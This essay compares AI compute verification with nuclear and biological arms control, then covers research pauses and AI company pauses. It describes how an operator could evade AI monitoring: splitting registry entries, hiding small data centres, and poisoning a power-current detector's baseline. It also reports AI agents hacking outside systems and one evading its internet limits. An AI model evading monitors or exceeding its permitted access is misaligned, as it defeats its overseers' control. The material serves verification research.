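The real uncertainty is larger than 1 per cent. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist and that public information links 15.7 million of them to an owner. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Governments could narrow this gap by demanding sales records. Inspectors would then have to trace several years of chip movements, much as the IAEA examined old operating records in South Africa to check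 that the government had declared all its enriched uranium.

### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

The worst failure of nuclear safeguards happened in Iraq, a member of the NPT, and did not involve measurement error. Inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq declared and found the declared material where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in neighbouring buildings that the inspectors did not enter. Other governments learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

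The negotiators of the original safeguards concentrated on declared facilities. Baker collects several explanations from experts: the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought few countries could produce bomb material on their own, and doubted governments would let inspectors go wherever they liked. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement, and safeguards did not reveal those either.

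In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that accept it must declare more of their activities, including the manufacture of centrifuges and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, can take swabs anywhere in the country to test for particles of uranium or plutonium. But they can't search a whole country, so they rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. Other governments are more likely to believe evidence from an inspection than one government's suspicion.

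The stronger system is slow and has faced few tests. In 2021, 132 states had both the basic agreement and the protocol in force, and the IAEA was still checking 60 of them for undeclared nuclear material or activities. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapon while applying the protocol, and Iran denies it. Inspectors in Iran took samples at three suspect sites and found uranium particles that the government struggled to explain.

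### How the superpowers checked each other

The Soviet Union feared spying, so it refused inspections in the arms control talks that led to the 1972 agreements. Each side instead relied on its own satellites and radar, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Satellite images could show missile silos but not how many warheads were inside each missile, so this method suited a limit on launchers better than a limit on warheads.

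The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. The two countries exchanged lists giving the location and size of each of their missiles. Inspectors visited the sites to check the lists, mostly by counting and by using tape measures. The United States also stationed about 30 monitors outside a Soviet factory in Votkinsk that had assembled banned missiles and still made a permitted one that looked similar. The monitors watched the factory's fence and, without ever going inside, checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile, using an X-ray scanner if necessary. Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Utah.

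New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year. The two countries also regularly exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, each of which had its own identification number, and reported when they moved or destroyed one. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts opened its front end and laid a soft cover over the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. People working on AI verification want a similar way to answer one agreed question without revealing anything else. The New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

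Baker finds only one accusation of a serious secret violation of a treaty with extensive inspections. In 2014 the United States said that Russia had developed and tested a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The treaty's inspections had ended 13 years earlier, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was good enough because it caught the violation, although it did not save the treaty.

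*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) says that an agreement is only as strong as the parties' ability to verify it. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is a partial exception. It had no verification measures of its own, and American intelligence agencies doubted that they could confirm Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections ended. They expected Russia to comply anyway, because keeping the extra weapons was expensive. Verification matters most when a party would gain by cheating, as supporters of an AI treaty usually assume.

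### The Soviet programme and the missing inspectors

The BWC bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, but it sets no numerical limits. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted these terms partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. President Nixon had already given up the American programme in 1969.

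The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention and then expanded its own programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made drugs and vaccines. At its height it employed some 30,000 people, and its scientists worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

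American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts told them the work was defensive. What the experts saw left them unconvinced, but they could not prove otherwise on the spot. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites. Russia then sent teams to American drug companies' plants, which the companies disliked. The arrangement collapsed within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

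Biological laboratories are hard to inspect because the same equipment can serve peaceful or military purposes. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory needs anthrax to study defences against it. Counting the stock is of little use to inspectors, since a few cells can grow into a large quantity within days and staff can sterilise a tank before inspectors arrive. Finding weapons-grade uranium in a plant that should be making reactor fuel establishes a violation, but inspectors who find anthrax still have to show what it was meant for.

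Determined inspectors can sometimes uncover a biological weapons programme. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, than its hospitals could have needed. In 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme. But this took four years, even though Iraq had been defeated and the Security Council had ordered it to give inspectors access.

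In 1995 members of the BWC began to negotiate a verification protocol. The draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants, and allowed routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. Both objections had some force, but they are hard to resolve together, because inspectors with enough access to catch a cheat would also see more secrets.

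The convention still has only a small support office and annual declarations that many members do not submit. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen it, with verification on the agenda. The group decides by consensus, and its sixth session, in August 2025, ended without an agreed package. It is supposed to finish before the next review conference, due by the end of 2027. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how it would work. Software might well find suspicious patterns in scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, but somebody would still have to visit the suspect laboratory, and the convention gives nobody the right to do that. Governments that distrust one another would also have to agree on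 whose software to trust.

An industry can be dual-use and still be inspected. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. Chemistry is easier to monitor than biology because governments were able to list the most dangerous chemicals and the ingredients needed to make them, and because a militarily useful stock runs to tonnes.

### Baker's qualified optimism

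In research done mainly under contract to OpenAI, Baker compares the likely objections to AI verification with objections that governments overcame in nuclear arms control. The comparison covers only training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. The chips would have built-in features to help inspectors, such as an activity log that reveals any tampering.

The superpowers told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles, and states have allowed inspectors near secret centrifuge designs and covered warheads. Secrecy therefore need not rule out AI inspections, even though governments and companies may not want to reveal where their data centres are and may worry about foreigners getting close to valuable software. On a rough estimate, AI inspections would cost no more than inspections of nuclear plants, for which the IAEA budgeted about $150 million in 2022. There is no precedent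 for inspecting AI, but inspections could start small, as nuclear ones did. The IAEA first covered research reactors, then all declared facilities, and only began to look seriously for secret ones in the 1990s.

This optimism depends on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing what is on it. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, whose powers they could extend quickly when needed. Baker argues that the remaining difficulties would then be no worse than those nuclear negotiators handled.

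The nuclear record supports this argument less than it seems to. Baker reports that the strongest system of each type has had no known major failure. But each has faced at most a few known attempts at a serious violation. If a system has caught three attempts out of three, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37 per cent, since a system with that rate would catch all three about 5 per cent of the time. Nobody can count the attempts that went unnoticed. However, there may have been few attempts because states expected inspectors to catch them, which would be a success the count leaves out.

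Governments have barely started on a first inspection system for AI. The United States and China have agreed to talk and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither may inspect the other's data centres. Panda and McKeon think politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same with AI. They advise doing the technical work now, before a political opening comes. In 1988, for example, American and Soviet scientists measured the force of nuclear tests at each other's sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Two treaties the countries had signed in the 1970s took effect in 1990, with stronger verification. The United States and China could start with a similar trial at one data centre in each country.

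Experts at a February 2026 roundtable were more doubtful about copying the IAEA. They noted that private companies lead AI development, that AI's dangers are less certain than those of nuclear weapons, and that people in the two fields do not yet share a language. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports the discussion, recommends building norms and confidence step by step. This is compatible with Baker's second condition, because the IAEA's powers also grew in steps. But that growth took decades, and the largest step came after Iraq had nearly built a bomb.

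### Finding hidden data centres

An AI agreement based on chips would need inspectors to track new chips, find existing ones and check what known chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including 2025 studies from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and from MIRI. Most of the proposals concentrate on checking known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, since few companies make them, but that inspectors will fail first at finding hidden data centres.

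Their estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The table combines these estimates with the time each size of data centre would need for two training runs, using the same assumptions about speed as before.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders could see | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 79 years |
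| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large cooling plant on a small building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 1 month |

A program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one in its sample above about 10,000 chips, or 10 megawatts, and missed every one below that size. This threshold rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A government might also be able to hide a larger site by disguising it, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

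Proposals differ greatly in how much work they would create for inspectors. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. A data centre of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed the training limit in a month. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which 10,000 chips would take about eight years to reach. The lower limit would prevent more training runs but would be much harder to enforce.

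### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors who know where a data centre is still need to know what its chips are computing. The simplest method is a registry in which the operator records details of each job, such as which model it trained and how large the job was. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an operator could probably falsify a basic registry, for example by recording one large training run as several small ones. A fuller registry would hold copies of the model from different stages of training, together with the data and settings, so that an inspector could repeat part of the run and compare the result. It is easier to prove that chips are doing nothing, because the operator can take them out of their racks and stack them on a table. MIRI's draft treaty would require chips to be switched off whenever there was no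 reliable way to verify what they were doing, and inspectors would keep checking that they were off.

Another approach is to measure a chip's electricity use from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment on one Nvidia H200. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the chip's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detection program learned the current patterns of two permitted activities, running a finished model and sitting idle, and flagged anything else. Although the program had been given no examples of training, it caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

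The method depends on an honest recording at the start, much as nuclear accounting depends on a correct first inventory. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with 340 five-second samples of permitted work. Adding 18 samples of training, 90 seconds in total, made the program miss every sample of a run in which training and permitted work shared the chip, with no sign that anything was wrong. An operator who slipped in that much training during the inspectors' first visit could cheat from then on.

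False alarms would also be a problem at scale. The program raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might respond only when the program flagged many chips at once, since a large training run needs many of them. The results are promising but preliminary, because the experiment used a single chip and a small model and did not include an operator who adjusted the disguise to fool the detector.

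Rival governments are also unlikely to trust chips or monitoring devices that the other side built. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* explains a way round this proposed by Naci Cankaya, a researcher on AI verification. Data would enter and leave the building as light through glass fibres, and a splitter with no electronics would send a copy of the traffic to the inspectors' own computer inside the building. That computer could send out only short fingerprints of the data, which the operator would check first. Later the inspectors would choose some results at random, and both sides would repeat the calculations behind them in a sealed room, which only the verdict would leave. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper with Cankaya as contact author, covers the technical side of recording the traffic.

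If 1 per cent of the results broke the rules, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss them is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Three hundred clean checks therefore give inspectors 95 per cent confidence that violations make up less than 1 per cent of the traffic, however large the data centre is. But the scheme suits models that are answering questions better than models in training. A secret training run need not send anything out of the building until it has finished, so the traffic would not reveal it. The post suggests that newer training methods, which let groups of chips work separately for longer, might make training easier to check in pieces.

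Cryptography may help protect secrets during verification. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that it did so correctly, without showing the data. That would be better than having inspectors look at sensitive equipment. But these techniques can't show that the first party has declared all its computers, so someone would still have to look for hidden ones.

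### What inspectors could use today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check an agreement. Three use equipment: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power. The other three, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, rely on people and need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they say a determined state could probably get round the equipment until engineers have done much more work on it.

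Biopreparat shows the risk of relying on insiders to expose a secret program. Tens of thousands of people worked for it, yet some fifteen years passed before a senior insider told the West what it was doing. A secret AI project in a democratic country might be exposed sooner, because AI researchers there change jobs, talk to journalists and publish their work. But whistleblowing would be most dangerous, and probably rarest, in the countries where outsiders most needed it.

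Inspectors could already use some of the equipment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 possible mechanisms by how ready they are. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Power meters can show that a building is doing a lot of computing, though not what kind. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters that track its operations, but the company made them for finding faults, and an operator could probably tamper with them. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least developed. These include meters inside the chip that can't be secretly altered and mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model. By one estimate in the study, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Al Ramiah and colleagues,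 who want hardware limits on training, also acknowledge that some of the mechanisms they propose are not ready.

Baker's technical condition is therefore some way from being met. Ansari suggests lowering the standard so that inspectors can detect tampering with a chip, even if they can't prevent it. The IAEA's seals work this way, since anyone can cut one but not without leaving evidence. The standard works only if inspectors return often enough to find a broken seal before the cheat has finished. A nuclear inspector might have months to do this, but 100,000 chips could finish the training run in the earlier example between two monthly visits.

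More people in the industry now want the work done. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The request did not commit any company to letting inspectors in. Amodo works on verification technology and hosted the chip used in Kimpson's experiment, so it stands to benefit if the field succeeds.

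### Whether AI is closer to uranium or to anthrax

For now, frontier training is more like the nuclear case than the biological one, because it depends on large sites and on chips that inspectors can count. Inspectors could try to check a limit on training runs, such as a ban on those above 10^26 FLOP. The INF Treaty similarly used a measurable limit, defining the missiles it banned by their range.

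A trained model is more like a pathogen, since its weights are easy to copy and an operator can delete them before an inspector arrives. A ban on using AI for dangerous research would depend on people's intentions, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, leaving inspectors little to count. A ban on building superintelligence would be hard to check for a similar reason, unless governments could agree on a measurable sign of it.

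AI also has an advantage over both, because an inspector can repeat part of a calculation and check whether it gives the same result, provided the operator has kept the right records. Nobody can do this with last year's work in a plutonium plant or a fermenter. The fuller registries and random checks are therefore worth developing even before anyone has signed a treaty, because inspectors can't later repeat calculations that nobody recorded.

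How long inspectors can verify frontier training depends mainly on how fast better algorithms reduce the number of chips it needs. A model that now takes 10,000 chips ten months to train needs a data centre that a satellite can probably find. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then in a little over four years 100 chips will be enough to train it in the same time, and they would fit in a container behind almost any office building.

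## When researchers have paused their own work

An agreement needs less inspection if the people doing the work want to stop. Physicists tried to withhold dangerous results in 1939, and biologists have paused or renounced risky experiments three times since 1974. In 2026 AI companies began to pause parts of their own work.

### Keeping fission secret

In 1935, Leó Szilárd first proposed that physicists studying chain reactions share their results only with one another, in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. His British colleagues thought his chain reaction unworkable and secrecy alien to science, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilárd proposed secrecy again in New York in January 1939, after the discovery of fission.

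In early 1939 only two groups in the world, one at Columbia and one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris, were checking whether splitting uranium releases the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Joliot's group published first, in March, but reported only that neutrons were released, not how many. By then the Columbia physicists had estimated about two per fission and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to hold them.

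Szilárd and his friends then worked out a scheme that protected each physicist's claim to a discovery. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt proved who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

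Joliot refused to join the pact in early April. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep an agreement whose only visible backers were two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy. Joliot's team also hoped to raise money for nuclear power, which would be harder if someone else published first. An American news release had also wrongly suggested that a group in Washington had beaten them to their discovery.

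Columbia then released its papers, about three weeks after asking the journal to hold them. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

A second attempt to withhold fission research, in 1940, worked. Szilárd held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper explaining how a reactor could produce what we now call plutonium. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. *Atomic Energy for Military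 Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account from 1945, describes this arrangement as purely voluntary and still nominally in force that June.

Szilárd had pushed for secrecy both times, and both schemes protected credit for discoveries. But by June 1940 France was falling to Germany, the request came from a committee of the National Research Council, and only Americans had to agree. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The physicists also had less to give up than in a full pause, because they stopped publishing their research but continued doing it.

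It is hard to say how much the secrecy achieved. Weart thinks publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German physicists had wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, agrees that withholding the measurement probably kept Germany dependent on heavy water. But he adds that Soviet physicists published accurate results for graphite in 1940 and that the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

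Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, cast more doubt on the importance of the secret. They calculate that the purest graphite Germany made in quantity contained almost five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the best American graphite. The Americans had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke even for making steel. The Germans might have learned from Fermi's figure that pure graphite would work, but they would still have had trouble making it.

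Turner kept his idea secret, but by Ord's account, German scientists worked out the same plutonium route two months later, in July 1940. The Soviet Union learned of it only in 1943, from spies, though Soviet scientists had already guessed that America was working on a bomb because well-known scientists had stopped appearing in American journals. Katja Grace, whose conclusions appear in MIRI's *New report* (2015), judges that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because that project fell far behind for other reasons.

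### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join a piece of DNA from one organism to the DNA of another. Bacteria could then copy the result, called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people, since the usual laboratory species, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues, writing on behalf of the National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. The New Atlantis article *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* points out that the technique had no practical application yet and had harmed nobody.

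Researchers seem to have kept to the pause for the seven months until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk, but that the riskiest experiments should remain off limits. The most original precaution was to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

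Critics have long said that Asilomar served the scientists' own interests. In their view, as The New Atlantis describes it, the experts limited public participation and wrote their own guidelines to avoid burdensome government regulation. The writer Irving Kristol said more bluntly that scientists who talk of social responsibility usually "want more power than they have".

The record partly supports the critics. The organisers kept biological weapons and genetically altering humans off the agenda, and biologists later lobbied against several bills in Congress, none of which passed. But the scientists gave up experiments they wanted to do and accepted rules that a government agency could enforce by withdrawing funding. Giving the public more say would not necessarily have led to a ban. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for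 some months while a panel of residents studied them, then let them go ahead with a few extra precautions.

### The ferret experiments and the 2012 moratorium

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about half of those with confirmed infections have died. The true death rate may be lower because doctors miss mild cases. In 2011 virologists disagreed about whether the virus could evolve to spread among mammals. Two teams tested this in ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* describes both experiments.

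Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered an Indonesian strain of H5N1 and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air, which took as few as five mutations. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic, and after a few more mutations the hybrid also spread between ferrets in separate cages. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died, so it may have become less deadly as it became more contagious.

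An American biosecurity advisory board at first recommended unanimously that the two papers leave out the exact mutations, in case terrorists used them. In January 2012, during the dispute, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and let governments discuss the risks. The board changed its mind that spring, and both papers came out in full.

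The halt lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers announced that it had served its purpose, and those outside the United States who had no American funding could resume at once if their governments agreed. The others had to wait for new federal rules, which came the next month. The moratorium delayed follow-up experiments, but Fouchier and Kawaoka had already done the work that made them famous, and they published it during the halt. The criticism of Asilomar applies more strongly here, because the people who wanted to resume decided when the discussion had lasted long enough. In 2014 the American government made the decision instead, when it stopped funding some of this research.

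### The warning against mirror life

The biologists' most recent effort concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In the worst case, it would spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

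In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the dangers of mirror bacteria. They recommended that nobody try to create them, and that funders not pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up. The scientists thought success was at least a decade away, so most of them were giving up a distant goal rather than current work.

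They also did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. At conferences in 2025, researchers mostly agreed that nobody should build a mirror organism, but disagreed about how close to one their work should come. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would make the drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The recommendation would put some pressure on governments, but no treaty obliges them to follow it.

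### What the lasting agreements shared

| Case | Who proposed it | Who had to agree | What they gave up | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Szilárd and friends | Columbia, Paris and a few others | Being first in print, and perhaps funding | About three weeks | Joliot's refusal |
| Fission, 1940 | Szilárd, then Breit | American physicists and editors | Prompt credit | About five years, on paper | Official secrecy overtook it |
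| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Berg and ten colleagues | Laboratories worldwide | Months of work | Seven months | Agreed precautions |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 others | A few dozen researchers | Follow-up experiments | One year | The researchers' own decision |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Anyone who might try, and their funders | A distant goal | Still in force | Only evidence of safety would |

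Having few participants helps a plan last, but it is not the only factor. The 1939 plan failed even though only two groups were doing the crucial experiment, while the 1974 pause held across many laboratories. The plans that lasted mostly had a gatekeeper who could deal with people who would not cooperate. In 1940 the gatekeepers were journal editors. Later it was the NIH, which paid for much of the work on recombinant DNA and for both ferret experiments.

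Most of the biologists could also see how they might safely start again, which makes a pause easier to accept. Very little money was at stake. Berg recalled in *Nature* in 2008 that most scientists at Asilomar worked for public institutions and could speak without worrying about commercial interests, which was no longer true of biologists by then. Joliot, who hoped to develop nuclear power, came closest to having a commercial interest, and he refused. These are only a handful of cases, though, and historians are less likely to have written about proposed pauses that everyone ignored.

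### Letters and pledges about AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It cited gain-of-function research as work that society had paused before. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer announced a pause in response. Berg's group had offered to postpone its own experiments, whereas most people who signed the AI letter were asking others to stop. One exception, Elon Musk, launched a new AI company four months later.

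The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, like the mirror life warning, set conditions for going ahead but no time limit. But mirror life has few commercial backers, whereas several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build superintelligence.

From 2023, Anthropic's safety framework committed the company to pause its work if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

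Suppose a company with a condition like this is three months ahead of a rival that keeps working at the same pace. It could pause for two weeks and lose only about a sixth of its lead, but a six-month pause would put it three months behind. If all the leading developers adopted the same condition and none had a clear lead, none would have to pause. Joliot had a similar worry in 1939, when he expected someone else to publish first if he waited.

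Developers have since begun to ask for help in slowing down together. Leading figures in the industry did so in "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter to the American government. In September Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself only to the independent evaluators.

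The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary because Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Donald Trump rejected guardrails on AI and later promised never to "stifle" it. So the companies had agreed to let evaluators in but not to slow down.

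### The company pauses of 2026

The companies stopped some work that summer after AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computer systems. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outside evaluators and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Such environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success.

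In early August, OpenAI paused any internal work on its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model if the work did not meet stricter security controls, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability. It also paused the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began to release Astra six days after that run restarted.

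A wider pause followed in late September, after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would halt all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Tools include anything that lets a model act outside its own text, such as a web browser. The company said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

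These pauses show that an AI company can stop work despite competition. OpenAI held up valuable work even though no law required it to and its rivals were free to continue. Two of its decisions also went beyond responding to an incident. It restricted work on Astra partly because of what the model might be able to do, and it shelved GPT-6.1 because of the results of its own tests.

These pauses are much weaker evidence that the industry would accept a long halt. The August pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI was soon releasing a more powerful model. Each company acted alone, on its own systems, and set its own conditions for resuming. A company has good commercial reasons for a limited pause, since customers and regulators will blame it for whatever its agents break into. That gives it no reason to stop developing a model that behaves well in tests but might be dangerous in the hands of a rival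 government.

Outsiders would also find a broken promise harder to notice in AI than in the earlier cases. A physicist who broke the 1939 pact would have done so by publishing, and a biologist gains little from a forbidden experiment that can't be published. An AI company can use a model internally for months without publishing anything. Independent evaluators could tell outsiders whether work had stopped, if they were allowed to see all the companies' computing and speak freely about what they found.

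## How governments oversee gain-of-function research, and what AI developers borrowed

The US government has rewritten its rules on gain-of-function research three times since October 2014, when it paused funding for some of this research, but it still hasn't clearly defined the experiments it is trying to control. AI developers have borrowed the idea of graded safety levels from biology, and their rules have some of the same weaknesses as the government's.

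### From a funding pause to a ban

The White House ordered the 2014 pause after several accidents at federal laboratories unrelated to the ferret experiments. It stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let about half of them continue.

A review system replaced the pause in December 2017. A project needed special review if it was likely to enhance a pathogen to the point where it would spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill. Strains found in nature did not count. The funding agency sent proposals it thought might qualify to a committee in the Department of Health and Human Services. By early 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects. Such experiments may be rare, or the agencies may have sent too few proposals, and outsiders had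 no good way to tell which.

COVID-19 exposed a gap in this rule, because the virus kills a small share of the people it infects but spreads so easily that it killed millions. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that a federal advisory board had drafted a proposal to review work on less deadly pathogens too. The May 2024 policy referred to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, it did so because "gain of function" was too vague. The policy would require review of more studies than before, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the rules were narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter rules since the ferret experiments, gave the policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that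 he was mainly disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work.

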